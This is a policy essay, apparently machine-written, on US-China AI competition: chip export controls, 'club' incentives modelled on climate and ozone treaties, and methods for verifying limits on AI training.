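A lead long enough to reassure Washington could alarm Beijing. Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic reacted to Mythos in similar terms, saying that China was still sharpening swords while its rival had set up a Gatling gun. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

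One possible reaction is a Chinese move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing might make a move it otherwise would not if it believed American companies were about to use those chips to build decisively powerful AI. It also warns of pre-emptive attacks on data centres by either side. On this view, the danger grows as the restrictions succeed. However, the article offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, and suggests they have probably not worked out what a decisive AI lead would mean. Anthropic, also without direct evidence, expects the opposite, that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression.

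By May 2025 China had retaliated against the controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for products such as electric cars. The Cairo Review expected the bans to cause production stoppages in the short term and, later, the cost of building new supply chains. Such pressure could force the United States to relax the controls, and it would then lose its lead while relations with China remained hostile. In 2026 China threatened countermeasures over American action against distillation.

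The Cairo Review also argues that the controls have blocked progress on a global safety regime, which it says cannot work without China. The 2026 talks show that controls and diplomacy can at least coexist. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But the talks have produced no binding limits on developers, and before the September summit China's foreign ministry warned that "narratives of threat" were hindering AI governance. The controls may therefore reduce what the two governments can agree on without stopping them from meeting.

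### Whether China negotiates more seriously from behind

Anthropic holds that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. Its paper gives no example of China conceding more because it had fallen further behind. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company more generally for stating beliefs about China with unfounded confidence.

The best recent evidence that a larger lead would make AI safer is that official talks resumed after Mythos showed how far ahead an American company was. But Mythos also showed how dangerous AI could be in a cyberattack, and fear of that could have led both governments to resume talks regardless of who was ahead.

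A theoretical model supports the second explanation. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes the model, which was developed at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute and represents a race between two countries. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake. The follower stops doing this if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence of dangerous incidents might achieve more than denying it chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

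In the same model, a larger prize for the winner leaves less room for agreement. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" and Amodei's comparison with swordsmen both describe a very large prize.

Amodei's own historical example gives Anthropic's claim little support. He offers the SALT arms-control talks as a model for an agreed speed limit on AI that improves itself. But the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, after it had largely caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Satellites could also count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express puts it. A longer American lead would not make the two data centres easier to tell apart.

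A lead also changes what the United States wants. Trump explained in September why he would not cooperate with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was mainly rejecting joint development, which could give away secrets, and he did agree to a channel for reporting incidents. But a safety agreement needs both governments to be willing, and a longer lead could make the United States less interested in one even if it made China more eager.

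### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia and other supporters of chip sales think America would be better off with China as a customer. They argue that Chinese developers who build on American chips and software remain dependent on American suppliers, and that the sales fund the research that keeps those suppliers ahead.

McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, makes a broader case for trade in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*. He estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He argues that China's leaders would have less to lose from invading Taiwan if their economy did not depend on the rest of the world. But he also wants to keep technology that threatens American security out of China's hands. China would still depend heavily on foreign trade if it could buy everything except the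 most advanced chips.

Nvidia has large sums at stake: $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its third quarter of 2026 and, on Jefferies' forecast, $44 billion to $62 billion of next year's revenue because of the rule on rented chips. But as long as Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, losing a Chinese sale takes little money away from research. The argument that lost sales reduce research funding would be much stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

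It is also hard to make a country depend on American chips if it doesn't want to. China already blocks imports of H200s that the United States would allow. A supplier can threaten to withhold future chips, but those already in China will keep working for years. During that time, they would shorten China's lag in AI, which gives defenders time to prepare.

### What a slowed rival can still do

A longer lead would not help equally against the four ways in which non-adopters can undercut a safety standard.

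| Form of undercutting | Likely effect of a longer lead |
|---|---|
| Developers move to a laxer country | Little, if that country can still buy chips |
| A non-adopter's developers overtake | Adopters can afford longer delays before this happens |
| A non-adopter releases a model that adopters withhold | The release comes later |
| Adopters weaken their own rules | Uncertain; Trump cites the lead as a reason not to slow down |

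Open-weight releases remain a problem however long the lead is, because a Chinese developer that is 18 months behind can still publish an untested model 18 months later. American developers could delay that release further by withholding the models the Chinese developer learns from. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow American work so closely. That is about the lead Anthropic hopes for, but American companies would lose a good deal of business by withholding their models.

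How much the delay is worth depends on the danger. In 18 months, software companies could find and repair many of the flaws that a new model might exploit. Biological weapons are harder to prepare for because, as Amodei notes, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He says a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass American or European regulators, several times the lead Anthropic wants. Governments can approve a vaccine much faster in an emergency, however.

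## Chip access as a reason to adopt the standards

Besides using chip restrictions to hold a non-adopter back, a group of democracies could use them to persuade it to adopt the standards, by offering to sell it chips once it does. If that worked, premise 2 would no longer be true and the adopters would have less need of a lead.

### Denial and inducement

Denial keeps chips from a state whatever it does, while inducement withholds them only until the state meets a condition. The two can look identical for years, since officials refuse the same licences either way. The difference would show if China passed a law requiring developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons and to withhold any that failed. Chips would then start to ship under inducement but not under denial.

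A government can hardly offer a state chips for adopting the standards while also trying to keep that state behind in AI, because the offer works only if the other side believes the chips will come. Amodei fears what an authoritarian government could do with the best AI, and better testing in China would not remove that fear. Selling China the chips would also give up the lead that supporters of restrictions want. Each time an American official insists on staying far ahead, Beijing has another reason to expect a new condition as soon as it meets the old one.

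American policy is mostly to deny China advanced chips. Washington has traded exceptions for other things, but it has not yet asked for a safety standard in return. *Sharper* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, describes how the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell China some chips in return for a 15% fee. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Washington rolled back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its controls on rare-earth magnets. The conditions for an H200 licence cover the chip, the number sold and who uses it, but not how the user tests its models. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

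Other countries have come closer to getting an offer. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have given swing states a reason to adopt American technology standards and protections in exchange for chips. Fifteen countries have since signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica as more transactional than Biden's policies, with members apparently chosen for what they can supply. Trump has announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, which would leave him less to offer these countries.

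### The terms of Amodei's coalition

In his June essay, Amodei sets out six terms for the coalition he wants democracies to form.

1. Members share chips and chipmaking machines freely and work together to deny them to adversaries.
2. They adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and their police and intelligence services cooperate against misuse.
3. They spread AI's economic benefits, for example by aligning their approval of new drugs, and help developing countries use AI.
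4. They defend one another against adversaries' AI, with shared intelligence and enough cyberdefenses, drones, manufacturing and classified computing power.
5. They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
6. They coordinate economic support if AI causes job losses that spread across borders.

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit less like-minded states willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and wants it to become steadily less attractive to stay outside. But he expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression.

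The coalition can offer chips as an inducement and also withhold them, as long as it does so with different states. A Gulf monarchy that wants data centres might accept the safety rules and some limits on surveillance. China's Communist Party would have to give up methods of control that help keep it in power, and no supply of chips is likely to be worth that. Amodei's coalition is therefore formally open to China but in practice amounts to denying it chips.

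An earlier proposal, Chips for Peace, would require less of states. Cullen O'Keefe, who proposed it, told Lawfare that he adapted it from Atoms for Peace, the American policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Members would regulate AI for safety, share its benefits and stop nonmembers from undercutting either commitment, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. Under the plan in O'Keefe's Lawfare article, a state loses access if it fails to comply. China could in principle comply without changing its form of government.

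### How a club penalises outsiders

Economists call this kind of arrangement a club. Its members share the cost of something that benefits them all, and accept rules in return for advantages that outsiders don't get. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, uses the idea to explain why climate treaties fail and how one might succeed. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Each country therefore does best by letting others act, which economists call free-riding. A state that skips the tests but benefits from the safety of other countries' AI models is in a similar position.

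Nordhaus proposes that members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He argues that a club will last only if each member gains after paying its dues, no member wants to leave, and members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves.

He tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined. In his example, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and no tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside it. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. But countries may stay out if the rules are too expensive. At $100 a ton, most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

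A small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, so they have a reason to carry out a threat to impose one. Chip restrictions partly lack this advantage because refusing to sell a chip costs the seller money, though not much while Nvidia can sell the same chip to someone else. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but China has already retaliated by restricting mineral exports.

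Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, is more sceptical of trade penalties. A penalty must be severe to persuade a reluctant country, but threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. Countries that face penalties may also weaken the rules so that nobody has to impose the penalties. A chip club could fail in the same way if its members settled for a standard so weak that China could join without changing anything.

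### When a state would join

Applied to AI, the reasoning about clubs gives a simple condition. A state gains by joining if

p × V > C + S

V is the value of access to the coalition's chips, compared with what the state could get otherwise, and p is the state's own estimate of the chance that this access will come and last. C is the cost of complying with the standards. S is the strategic loss, which includes what foreign inspectors learn, any advantage rivals gain, and the danger of depending on a supplier that might cut the state off again.

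Suppose the coalition offers a state a ten-year agreement. Access is worth $40 billion a year until the state can make equally good chips itself, and nothing after that. Compliance costs $5 billion a year, and joining causes a one-time strategic loss of $100 billion. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that the state fully trusts the offer (p = 1).

| | Own chips in ten years | Own chips in two years |
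|---|---|---|
| Value of access | $400 billion | $80 billion |
| Cost of compliance | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Strategic loss | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Gain from joining | $250 billion | −$70 billion |

A state that needs ten years to make its own chips joins, but one that needs two years refuses the same offer. Joining for two years and then leaving would not help the second state, because it would still lose $30 billion. The state that needs ten years will also refuse if it distrusts the offer enough to put its chance of getting lasting access below 37.5% (150 ÷ 400).

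China's factories are probably closer to the ten-year case. Huawei will supply only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s suggests that it sees little value in second-tier chips or is wary of depending on American suppliers. Nvidia's newest chips would make a better offer, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

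After Washington's reversals over the H20, Beijing has little reason to trust an offer of chips. The OVERWATCH Act's ban would make it harder for a president to offer Blackwell chips. Congress could make an offer more believable by specifying in the law which standard a country must meet for the ban to end.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for inducing countries to join an agreement. It bans members from trading those chemicals, or products containing them, with nonmembers. Barrett reported in 2008 that members had never had to use the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members would have gained by carrying it out. Without the ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and offset part of the members' cuts.

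The treaty also offered rewards. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to cover the compliance costs of developing countries, which also had easier limits at first. The companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the replacements. Later evidence suggests that trade can encourage cooperation. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the treaty's amendments. Like the ozone treaty, treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste restrict trade with nonmembers (Shepherd, 2014, *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*).

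As with the ozone treaty, the threat to withhold supplies from states that don't join is credible, because governments that fear China's military will readily refuse to sell it chips. The promise to supply states that do join is not credible, because those governments would still have that fear after China joined, whereas no member of the ozone treaty wanted to keep India short of refrigerants once it had joined. Ozone loss also harmed every country, and replacing the chemicals was cheap relative to the benefit of preventing deaths from skin cancer. An agreement against AI-assisted biological weapons comes closest to meeting these conditions. An agreement that slowed AI development generally would cost its members far more.

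### Port inspections and CoCom

In shipping, countries can enforce safety standards without persuading every other country to adopt them. An owner can register a ship in a country with lax rules and fly its flag. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships in port under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. They apply international safety conventions even to ships whose flag state has not joined those conventions. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ports can ban repeat offenders.

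Port inspections work because cargo ships must enter ports to earn money, and their owners pay for any delay. A Chinese developer that sells an AI service in Europe is in much the same position under the EU's AI Act, but there is no comparable checkpoint for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Chips are easier to hold to a standard, because a coalition could refuse to supply them to any data centre, in any country, that did not admit its inspectors.

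The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is the main precedent for denying technology to other states. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used it to agree on lists of goods they would keep from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom operated without a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. In the 1980s, investigators found that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

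For most of its history, CoCom gave the Soviet Union no standard to meet in return for access, and so no reason to change its conduct. It came close to using access as an incentive only near the end, when members removed Hungary from the list of targets in 1992 after Hungary set up its own export controls. Like CoCom, chip restrictions depend on allies whose companies lose sales, above all the Netherlands and Japan. But far fewer companies can make advanced AI chips than could make the goods on CoCom's lists, so denial is easier to enforce.

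### What an agreement with China would have to verify

The United States and China could also accept the same limits directly, without joining the club. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would require or when they would apply. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how their pledge on military AI will work.

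Either side could secretly break a limit on AI development, so each would need a way to check on the other. Researchers at MIRI have written two studies of how to do this. MIRI campaigns against superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that a treaty could work. One of the studies, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), starts with finding the chips. Inspectors could count them in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

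A server could also check a chip's rough location remotely. The server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test with a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

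Inspectors would then have to show that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run, and one way is to account for the chips' time. Suppose the limit is 10^26 calculations. At 40% of full speed, H100s would need about 70 million chip-hours to reach it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its owner would have to account for at least 92% of them to rule out a violation. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work in a data centre that both countries trusted. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to anything else. Such a group could run a model for users but not take part in a large training run.

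Hidden chips are a harder problem. About 8,000 H100s could complete the same run in a year, and Epoch's central estimate of smuggling into China by the end of 2025 is more than 80 times that number. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that smuggled chips leave no formal records to trace. Governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty took effect or refuse to open military data centres.

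### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close each is to being used. The table gives the ratings for seven of them.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips a data centre holds | Usable now |
| Monitoring electricity use | That a large data centre is busy | Usable now, but cannot by itself identify AI training |
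| Classifying work from cloud data | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now with cooperative operators |
| Timing signals | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | How many calculations a chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic training records | How a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval | That all required parties approved a training run | Speculative |

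The methods most important to a treaty are the least mature. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop built-in counters, and another four years before enough chips have them. He thinks governments could accept hardware that reveals tampering even if it cannot prevent it, as nuclear inspectors do.

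Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing verification technology. Early verification therefore depends mainly on whether the United States and China would admit each other's inspectors. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, as evidence that rivals can agree to such inspections.

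A limit on training would be harder to maintain than a limit on missiles, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well. They would also have to act before anyone trained such a model. Barnett notes that training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few, and no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

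### Whether chip controls help verification

Chip controls can make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart observe that this reduces the number of governments whose cooperation an agreement needs. Barnett recommends controls on chipmaking machines for a similar reason. He thinks it would be considerably easier to track the output of the few factories that make advanced AI chips than to find chips they have already sold.

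The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement could help too. Ansari's ratings suggest that timing signals could soon verify the location of existing chips, but that strong protection against tampering still needs research. That protection matters because a state trying to hide its chips would tamper with them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls location verification "a proven technology", but Ansari's ratings don't support a claim that strong.

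Controls make verification harder when they push buyers to where outsiders cannot see them. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia leaves billing records with a foreign data centre. If the November rule drives it to Huawei chips at home, outsiders lose those records, and an American tracking requirement will not apply to the new chips. Bans on sales also create demand for smuggled chips. Ansari warns that export controls will lose their leverage if advanced chipmaking spreads, possibly before the best verification methods are ready.

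China has few plants that can make advanced chips or the memory they use, and inspectors could start counting what those plants produce, but only if Beijing let them in. Controls on chipmaking machines help keep the number of such plants small. Controls on the chips themselves have a more mixed effect, because they limit how many chips China has but make some of them harder to trace.

If verification were the only goal, it would probably be best to keep the controls on chipmaking machines and sell China trackable chips for data centres that admit inspectors. The seller could stop deliveries if the inspections stopped. China would also have more reason to believe this offer than a promise of later access, because it would receive chips as it complied. But the sales would shorten the American lead, so a government that cared most about staying ahead would have little reason to offer them.
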